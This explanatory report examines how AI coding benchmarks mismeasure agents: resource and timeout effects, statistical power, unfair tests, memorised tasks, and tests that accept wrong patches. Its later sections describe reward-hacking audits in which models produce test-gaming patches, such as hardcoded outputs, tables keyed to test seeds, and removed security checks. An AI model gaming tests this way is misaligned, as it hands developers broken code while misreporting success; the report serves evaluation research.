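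*Dissecting model behavior* compares Terminal-Bench 2 scores with and without limits on time and memory. GPT-5.2-codex scored 68.8% to GPT-5.2's 62.7% with the limits, and 73.7% to 74.6% without them. The margins of error are 4 to 5 points, so neither ranking is certain, but the limits created an apparent six-point lead for GPT-5.2-codex.

Time limits also make scores depend on the speed of the servers running the model. In experiments with shortened time limits, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found that the median GPT rollout spent 93–99% of its time waiting for the model's responses, compared with 32–73% for the Claude models. Slow servers would therefore reduce the GPT agents' working time more. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because server speed varies, but hasn't measured the effect.

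Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and leading models rarely run out of time. Users can tell from its version numbers which old results they can keep. They need new rollouts if the agent's resources or instructions have changed, but if only the tests have changed, they only need to grade the saved rollouts again.

Evaluators also need a rule for rollouts that the infrastructure interrupts. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) replaces these rollouts instead of scoring them, but counts timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) scores infrastructure failures as zero. If 5% of rollouts break at random and an agent solves 80% of the others, it scores 80% when broken rollouts are replaced and 76% when they count as zero.

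### Timed-out rollouts in training

In training, a timeout can count as a failure or the developer can discard the rollout. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Four rollouts pass, two fail and two run out of time, one of which had already fixed the bug but kept testing. In a simple version of the algorithms that compare rollouts of the same task, the model learns from each reward minus the group's average:

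| Treatment of timeouts | Passed | Failed | Timed out, bug fixed | Timed out, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Discard | +0.33 | −0.67 | no effect | no effect |
| Grade the code, halve the reward | +0.44 | −0.56 | −0.06 | −0.56 |

Scoring timeouts as zero teaches the agent to finish on time, but it also discourages good work that finished slightly late. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training a coding agent, about 20% of early rollouts ran out of turns or tokens and got zero. Rewards fell and training eventually collapsed. Grading the unfinished work then showed that 24.3% of those rollouts had solved the task. *SWE-Master* switched to the half-reward rule in the last row and excluded rollouts whose containers had failed to start.

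Discarding rollouts that time out avoids penalizing an agent for a slow server, but gives it no reason to stop in time. It also removes more data from hard tasks, where rollouts tend to be longer. In *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a rollout that exceeds its token budget gets zero, while one that exceeds its time limit has no effect on training. This seems sensible because the model controls how many tokens it writes but not how fast the servers produce them.

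Developers can easily mistake infrastructure faults for a problem with the training method. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that rewards improved only slowly and that the developers spent considerable effort adjusting the algorithm. An audit then found that about 16% of early rollouts contained at least one fault in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works.

### How large a difference has to be

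Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of SWE-bench Verified it takes to detect a real difference between two agents 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. With a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, or 4,500 rollouts per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each.

This calculation applies only to those 500 tasks. Someone who wants to know which agent is better at fixing bugs in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks. With *n* tasks and *m* rollouts of each task per agent, the standard error of the difference in scores is

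$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(d^2 + \frac{2w}{m}\right)}$$

where *w* is the average variance between rollouts of the same task, and *d* is how much the difference between the agents varies from task to task. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a *w* of 0.1125. For *d*, assume 0.2, meaning that the difference typically varies by 20 points between tasks. The table gives the smallest difference, in points, that would be statistically significant. The third column leaves out *d*.

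| Tasks | Rollouts per task | On these tasks | On tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 89 | 5 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 89 | 10 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference on tasks of this kind needs about 740 tasks with five rollouts each, or 2,300 tasks with one. The single-rollout plan needs fewer rollouts (2,300 per agent instead of 3,700), but the evaluator has to write and check about three times as many tasks.

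Published rankings often depend on smaller differences. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Fable 5 is second with 83.8% and GPT-5.5 is third with 83.2%, each with a margin of error of more than 2 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% with a different harness, a larger change than the gap between second and third place.

Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the agents ran with the same documented resources. Running more rollouts can't correct for unequal machines, because the agent with more memory has the same advantage in every rollout.

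## Tests that reject correct work

If a test requires something the agent had no way of knowing, it fails a correct patch every time it runs, so the score can be wrong even when repeated runs on identical machines reproduce it.

### Tests written for one particular fix

Developers write tests to confirm that their own fix works and to keep later changes from breaking it. SWE-bench and its successors use the same tests to grade somebody else's fix. An issue leaves many details open, such as the wording of an error message or the name of a new function, and the tests often check for the original developer's choices.

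*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, where a form widget for entering dates crashed when a request contained a very large year. The issue asks only for the crash to stop, but the hidden test requires the widget to return exactly the text "0-0-0". If an agent instead made the widget return whatever the user submitted, as it already does with other invalid dates, the patch would stop the crash but fail the test.

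The usual validation of a task can't reveal that its tests are too strict, because the reference solution always includes the specific choices those tests check for. To find this out, benchmark builders would need a second correct solution, written differently, and they rarely have one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tests that reject correct work. Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the task leaves open, so they can fail a patch that meets every requirement in the issue. Tests of unstated requirements check for functionality that the task description doesn't mention.

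OpenAI's example of an overly strict test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, ignored type hints (notes in the code that give a variable's type). The developer's fix included a new helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the file. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks like this from SWE-bench by dropping those with import errors, but neither their filter nor a later human review removed this one.

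The example of an unstated requirement comes from the mathematics library sympy. Its function nthroot_mod finds the values of *x* for which *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task description consists of one user's report that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The original pull request fixed that and two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported problem but failed the tests for the two issues that the description left out.

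### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude tasks whose tests reject correct work. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

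OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had unstated requirements, and 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Some of those may also have unfair tests, but o3 passed them consistently, so the tests can't have rejected its work often.

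Even the minimum is large compared with the score differences people used the benchmark to measure. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks.

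### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The instructions in SWE-Bench Pro are more detailed than the issues in SWE-bench. They list requirements and describe any new interfaces, which should reduce the number of unstated names. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

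An automated filter compared each task's instruction and tests with models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the repository, ran tests and looked at how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers assessed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

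It sorted the flaws into four categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, match categories in the earlier audit. Another category is misleading prompts, which direct the model to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In one task, the instruction's examples of a table-of-contents entry have one leading space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that copies the examples exactly will fail.

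The fourth category, low-coverage tests, errs in the opposite direction by letting incomplete fixes pass, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how many tasks reject correct work. Low coverage was the engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Without these tasks, the totals fall to 24.7% and 23.3%, so the two reviews agree more closely on unfair failures than on the totals.

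OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other developers can't use them to recalculate their own scores. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later revised the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and identified unstated test requirements as the main defect in 141 of the 731 tasks.

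### Names and paths missing from the description

Deciding whether a test is fair takes judgement, and OpenAI's two reviews reached different totals. Fei Ding's *What the Specification Did Not Say* (2026) uses a program to check a narrower question, whether the tests depend on a name, file path or exact value that the task description omits. The program reads test code in five programming languages, lists every such dependency and determines whether the agent could have found or inferred the missing detail. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real gaps.

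Ding applied the program to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work through a sequence of dependent changes, called milestones, reconstructed from a project's history. *SWE-Milestone* had already run its tests three times to remove flaky ones. Rerunning tests can't detect a missing name, because the resulting failure occurs every time.

In 25 of the 98 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that was neither stated nor inferable. Ding then compared build units, parts of the code that compile together with their tests, across 35 published runs. Units with a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable units without one failed in 48.4%.

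The affected units might also have been harder in ways the comparison didn't capture, so Ding tested the effect directly. Withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the unit's tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases. An agent that guesses one name wrong can therefore fail every test in the unit, including tests of features it implemented correctly.

Removing the affected tests did not disrupt the ranking of agents, but it shifted scores within individual repositories. The tests had also favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names. These gaps may therefore matter little to a buyer who only wants to know which agent is better overall, but the scores understate what the agents can do.

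The share of tasks with gaps seems to depend on where the descriptions come from. Ding audited four more benchmarks and found gaps in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but in almost none when the builders had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Human reviewers had similar findings for *SWE-sweep* (2026), a bug-fixing benchmark screened for overly specific tests. A majority of the four reviewers approved the tests for all 50 bugs in a sample.

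An agent can also fail a test because its code lacks a name that the agent should have known. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents develop a feature through several stages, each with its own specification. It examined the first failing test expectation in each of 60 failed stages. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations explicitly and implied another 12, and code already in the repository implied the remaining 14, so none was unfair by that standard. When the agent's code lacked a name that the tests needed, the current or an earlier specification contained that name about three-quarters of the time.

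In the 14 cases that depended on the repository, an auditor who read only the description and the tests could mistake an established project convention for an arbitrary requirement. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repositories partly for this reason.

### How often agents lose credit for correct patches

METR found much less evidence of unfair rejection on SWE-bench Verified. As part of a larger study of patches that passed the benchmark's tests, it asked maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 31 patches that had failed. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%).

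These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two organisations sampled differently. OpenAI started with tasks a strong model had trouble solving. METR's patches came from a pilot study and a follow-up check, so they were neither selected for difficulty nor a random sample. Even in a random sample, one unfair rejection in 27 issues would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 18%.

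The two groups also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject some correct solution. METR's maintainers judged the particular patch an agent had written, which could be wrong even if the tests were unfair. The maintainers were also strict, and would have merged only 68% of the human reference solutions they reviewed. If a patch worked but was badly written, it could fail both the tests and their review, and so would not count as an unfair rejection.

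The strength of the agents matters as well. METR's main study used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and weaker agents have more genuine failures. Suppose that a share *u* of tasks have tests that reject every correct patch except the original, that the remaining tasks have perfect tests, and that an agent writes a correct patch with probability *a* on any task. Then the share of its failures that are unfair is

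$$\frac{ua}{u + (1-u)(1-a)}.$$

If 10% of tasks have unfair tests that reject correct patches, correct patches make up 9% of the failures for an agent that gets half of its patches right and 66% for one that gets 95% right. The share rises because the better agent has fewer genuine failures. An audit of failed patches from 2024 could therefore find few correct ones, even if the same tests cause most of a leading agent's failures two years later.

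Aggarwal and Hu have more direct evidence from strong agents. They asked two language models to identify tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests require more than the task description states, and both models flagged 117 of the 500. The 30 best public submissions solved 31% of these tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could just have been harder, so the researchers collected 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests on these tasks without breaking any regression test. They had a model loosen only the test requirements it considered unstated, and 61% of the patches passed when graded again.

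Loosening any test will let some wrong patches through. To see how much of the 61% this might explain, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen a requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the looser ones, and most of those they inspected missed a case that the original test rightly covered. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tasks reject correct work. It doesn't show exactly how many of the 2,186 patches were correct, because the model might also have removed legitimate requirements from the flagged tests.

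If every patch that passed on the second grading counted as a success, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks (6.6 to 12 percentage points), and 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank. Ding, by contrast, found a stable ranking, but on a different benchmark and after removing tests instead of loosening them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) reports that the top ten agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are within 3.6 points of one another and statistically tied. Small corrections can therefore easily reorder them, and the new order may be no more meaningful than the old one.

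### Passing an unfair test from memory

An agent that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass an unfair test than one that relies on the description. SWE-bench's tasks come from public repositories, which many model developers train on, so a model may have already seen the function name or parameter that the hidden tests require.

OpenAI noticed this in its own GPT-5.2. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had this parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It was added in 4.1. An engineer who had read only the description would have had no particular reason to choose that name.

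GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI didn't establish how the model solved each one. Some of the passes may have been legitimate, because an agent can guess a name or work it out from similar code in the repository.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorisation by having GPT-5 prompt them about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference solution and the tests, and could change its approach based on their answers. A second model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't given the details away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini produced the exact change to Django's username validation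 from little more than the task's ID.

These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of their scores came from memory. Unfair tests lower scores and memorisation raises them, which makes agents hard to compare. If two agents are equally good at fixing bugs but only one remembers the names that the tests require, that agent will score higher and appear more skilled. Replacing the unfair tests would remove much of this advantage, although a model that remembers a whole solution could still use it to pass a fair test.

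OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro because of the broken tasks. Memorisation seemed to be a smaller problem there, and in the February tests no model could reproduce a complete reference solution word for word. But Ganhotra notes that the launch announcements for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both had footnotes about possible memorisation of SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

### Fixed answer keys for other agents

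Agents that don't write code can also lose credit for correct work if the grader compares it with a stored answer, because the answer's author may not have thought of every good solution. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench airline task because it proposed a ticket upgrade. An agent that missed that option and refused the customer's request would have passed.

A fixed answer key can't credit an unforeseen solution until somebody notices it and decides that it should count. Maintainers can then regrade the old rollouts. The maintainers of τ²-bench did this for its banking tasks after revising the grading, and published the leaderboard from before and after. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) recommends this practice for other benchmarks.

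In simpler cases, the rejected work is clearly correct. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write graders for agents that use tools. In one task, the agent inserts items with a tool that has an optional setting, and omitting the setting has the same effect as giving its default value. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a grader that required the default value to be written out, and it rejected four of nine correct solutions. The model had tested its grader before submitting it, but every correct example in those tests included the setting.

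An audit cited by Dong et al. found that about one in six failed runs on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld should have passed. At that rate, an agent with a reported score of 70% would have completed about 75% of its tasks, before subtracting any runs that were wrongly passed.

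## Tests that accept wrong work

A test suite checks a program on a limited set of inputs, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. At least half of the tasks in the original SWE-bench have only one fail-to-pass test, which makes this more likely. Wrongly accepted patches get less attention than unfair rejections because people tend to investigate failures but not passes. Estimates of how often tests accept wrong work range from under 1% to more than half, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

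### Four objections to a passing patch

A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong on a case the task states. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. The patch passed the hidden test, which has missing values in both inputs, but the patched function raises an error if only x has a missing value.

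A patch can also fix the reported problem but break something that the grader's regression tests don't cover. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a case from sympy. With automatic evaluation switched off, the library rejected points with whole-number coordinates, wrongly reporting the coordinates as imaginary. The reference solution corrected the faulty check, but an agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so the library began accepting points with imaginary coordinates.

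Other patches behave differently from the reference solution without being wrong. They may return results in a different order or produce a differently worded message when the task doesn't specify these details.

Finally, a patch may work but be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. The forEach function that METR reviewed in 2025 worked, but it had inadequate documentation and too few tests.

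If the score is meant to show whether the code works, only the seaborn and sympy patches are false positives. The badly documented function also counts as one if people read the score as the share of issues an agent can finish without help. A patch that differs harmlessly from the reference solution is never a false positive, but it is easy to miscount as one because the simplest way to look for wrong patches is to compare them with the reference.

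### Early measurements

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, studied HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions with an average of 9.6 tests each. Their tool, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to generate test inputs, altered these to produce many more, and compared each program's answers with the reference solution's. With an average of 764 tests per function, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models overtook ChatGPT. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order. Its function sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. It passed HumanEval's tests because the answers happened to come out sorted on those few inputs.

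For *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench. When an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results, two of the researchers checked the case by hand. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. The program that reads the test log also made errors. When a test's name and result were on separate lines, the program could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. A corrected version exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes.

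Wang and colleagues examined passing SWE-bench patches from three agents. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, instead of only the test files that SWE-bench runs, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests that pass on the agent's patch or the reference solution but not both. It found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these and could call only 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

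### Asking a model for wrong patches

The early studies examined patches from agents that were trying to solve the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead asked a model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. The November 2026 version covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The attacking model can read the issue and the fail-to-pass tests. It also sees the opening 30 lines of the reference solution, which it must not reproduce. It proposes up to three patches per task, and the benchmark's grader runs those in which the model reports fairly high confidence.

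Some passing patches are correct, so they go through two checks. A program first compares each patch's text with the reference solution, ignoring spacing and comments. For patches that don't match, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 probe inputs and labels each input by whether the issue states that case. The script runs twice on the reference solution, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on the patch. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the reference solution on any input.

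Rajan first used Claude Sonnet 4 and then the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the patches are plainly fake. One Django issue was about web responses built from a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to binary data. Sonnet 4's patch returned the word "memoryview" whatever the data was. Another patch set the database's security options only if the certificate file had the name used in the test.

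The tests were the same in all three rows of the table, so differences between the rows come from the attacker. The hackability rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, and a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. It also depends on the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but 35 different tasks (71%) over the three runs. An attacker that can read the tests could in principle pass almost any suite by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. As attackers improve, the rate should rise even for careful tests, which makes it less useful for telling good suites from bad ones. Rajan recommends naming the attacker and reporting several runs.

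The check against the reference solution also matters because it catches "exploits" that are correct fixes. Sonnet 4 got a patch through on 14 tasks, but on three of them it passed only with the real fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference solution, 31% of its passing "exploits" still matched it. The model may have remembered those fixes, or the correct fix may have been the shortest way to pass.

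The sample is small and covers only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories. With 11 hackable tasks out of 49, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4's rate is about 13% to 36%, which does not account for the choice of repositories. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches, but nobody read the 179 from Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the reference solution. Some of those may be valid alternatives, so the column for issue-stated inputs is safer to use, though a language model decided which inputs the issue states. The probes can also miss differences, which would make the rates too low.

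A hackable task inflates a leaderboard only if ordinary agents pass it with wrong patches. Rajan checked the results of 134 public submissions and found that they passed the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to arise because some tasks are very hard to pass by any means, and these count as unhackable. When Rajan pooled the three attacks and compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker had managed to pass, the difference was still statistically significant, though Rajan calls it "real but modest". Only four of the 39 tasks in that comparison were unhackable, so it rests on very little data.

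### Newer benchmarks and numerical answers

Rajan also attacked newer benchmarks, once with only what an agent would see and once with access to the tests. Here a hack counted only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed, so the results aren't comparable with the 57.8%. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. One SWE-bench Pro V2 task required a program that rewrites search queries, and the accepted patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The benchmark's makers had already spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing faulty tasks. For another 35 of the 100 tasks, a patch passed but the probes couldn't establish whether it was correct.

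Graders of scientific results need a tolerance for numerical differences, and that tolerance can be too loose. For 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan took the correct output and spoiled it in known ways, such as scaling it, shuffling its rows or replacing values with blanks. Five graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the minima were missing. In a separate test, an agent had an hour per task to find a shortcut. It completed its attack on 61 graders, including four of these five, and got past none of them. Spoiling correct output seems to reveal loose tolerances that an attacker misses.

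### Wrong patches among rewarded rollouts

Rajan examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B to see how many wrong patches a developer actually trains on, which an attacker's success rate doesn't show. Yang and colleagues had trained this model on their artificial bugs in the SWE-smith project and released 5,016 training rollouts, each kept because its patch passed the tests. The model learned to imitate these rollouts, so the tests determined what it learned, much as a reward does in reinforcement learning.

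Rajan could extract a patch from 3,973 of the rollouts. Only 280 patches matched the reference solution in their text. From the others, Rajan took one rollout per task in 12 repositories and ran the patches on probe inputs, with usable results for 873:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case described in the issue.
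- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the 169.

Of the other 109 patches in that review, the model classified 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. The harmless ones typically differed in the order or format of results, or in random numbers. In 15 cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. So 19.4% is a poor estimate of the share of rewarded patches that were wrong, even though it covers only inputs that the issue describes.

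The wrong fixes range from careless to elaborate. One patch removed two security checks from a login service. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table made for those seeds. Rajan counts both because they passed the tests and were wrong, regardless of why the agent wrote them.

The 6.9% figure depends on which model reviews the patches. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the same patches without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first model had judged wrong and judged another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% counting only fixes both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those either one did. No person labelled any of these patches. The models that wrote the probes and reviewed the patches all came from the same family, so they may miss the same errors. The 12 repositories weren't a random sample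 of the 123 in the data.

The review also left out 361 patches that differed from the reference solution only on inputs the issue doesn't describe. Many are probably harmless, but they could include one like the patch that disabled sympy's check for imaginary coordinates. The 6.9% covers only wrong behaviour on cases the issue describes, so the rate for all wrong behaviour may be higher.

Rajan got somewhat lower figures for two other public training sets. In data from R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed from the reference solution on a case in the issue, and 5.4% were judged wrong. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded rollouts (2.3%). Two of the nine passed without addressing the issue because the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same pull request.

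Rajan doesn't claim that these patches made the trained models worse. A few wrong examples among thousands of good ones might have little effect on a model trained to imitate them all, but reinforcement learning could make a successful shortcut more common.

### TestJack and the passes of leading agents

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a system of two AI agents to look for wrong patches among those that passed from recent leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, reads the patch and writes tests for the requirements it suspects the patch violates. It keeps only tests that the reference solution passes. If the patch fails one, the second agent checks whether the task description requires the behaviour being tested. The system refutes a pass if the second agent upholds at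 least one failed test.

TestJack starts from what the task asks for and uses the reference solution only to confirm that the expected answer is right. This avoids a problem with PatchDiff, which looks for any difference between two patches. If the task description leaves a requirement ambiguous, TestJack is supposed to report the description as faulty and leave the passing grade unchanged.

In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to let users of a small programming language replace every second element of an array, or all of its elements in reverse order. The agent's patch worked when the new values came from another array, but when a program assigned an array to its own reverse, the patch overwrote values it still had to read. The benchmark's tests missed this bug because they always used a separate array.

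TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing rollouts, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing rollouts | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied almost two-thirds of the rollouts. Without it, the share is 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks. The differences between benchmarks also partly reflect the agents, since the rollouts on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro all came from GPT-5.6 and the others from a mixture of models. DeepSWE uses tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests. Its high rate may have as much to do with the length of its tasks as with its tests, since an agent has more chances to miss a requirement when there are many.

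The number of refuted passes also depends on how strictly one reads the task description. To save work, Yao and colleagues took the tests written for a few rollouts on three of the benchmarks and ran them on every other rollout of the same task. These tests refuted 1,863 rollouts, but the full audit had refuted only about half of these. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions rather than incorrect tests. If so, the descriptions don't settle whether many of the patches are correct, and two versions of the same system reach different verdicts on them.

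### Why the two audits differ

Rajan's 57.8% is the share of tasks for which a model that was trying to cheat could get a wrong patch accepted, while TestJack's 34.4% is the share of accepted patches that violated the task, although most of the agents were presumably trying to solve it. On SWE-bench Verified, which both audits covered, the figures are 57.8% and 7.6%. These are compatible because a gap in the tests has no effect until an agent submits a wrong patch that the tests miss. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is more useful to someone reading a leaderboard. A developer who plans to train on the tasks also needs the share of tasks that can be cheated, because a model in training can find gaps that earlier agents never ran into.

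The audits are harder to reconcile on DeepSWE, where they measured nearly the same thing. Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, while TestJack refuted 43.5% of its DeepSWE passes. The models and rollouts differed, and Rajan left out some tasks with known faults, but this can hardly explain an almost 50-fold difference.

Most of the difference between TestJack's rate and Rajan's probably comes from the rule for calling a patch wrong. TestJack counts a patch as wrong if it fails one test that a reviewing agent considers fair, while Rajan counted a patch only if three models agreed that it was a wrong fix. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40.3%) gave a different answer from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's rate. Two models then screened the 542 independently,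 and both called 47 wrong. In a stricter review, 12 of these were confirmed as wrong, 20 were judged harmless and 15 remained uncertain. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound. The true share is likely to be between 0.9% and 43.5%, and people would have to read a random sample of the disputed patches to narrow that range.

### Patches that maintainers would refuse

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) used a broader standard. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason. They didn't know which patches people had written, though they may have guessed some.

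Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. They accepted 68%, and METR used that rate as a baseline. It divided each model's acceptance rate by the baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

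METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, in case the maintainers might have rejected good patches over minor problems. This time a patch counted as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this bar, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

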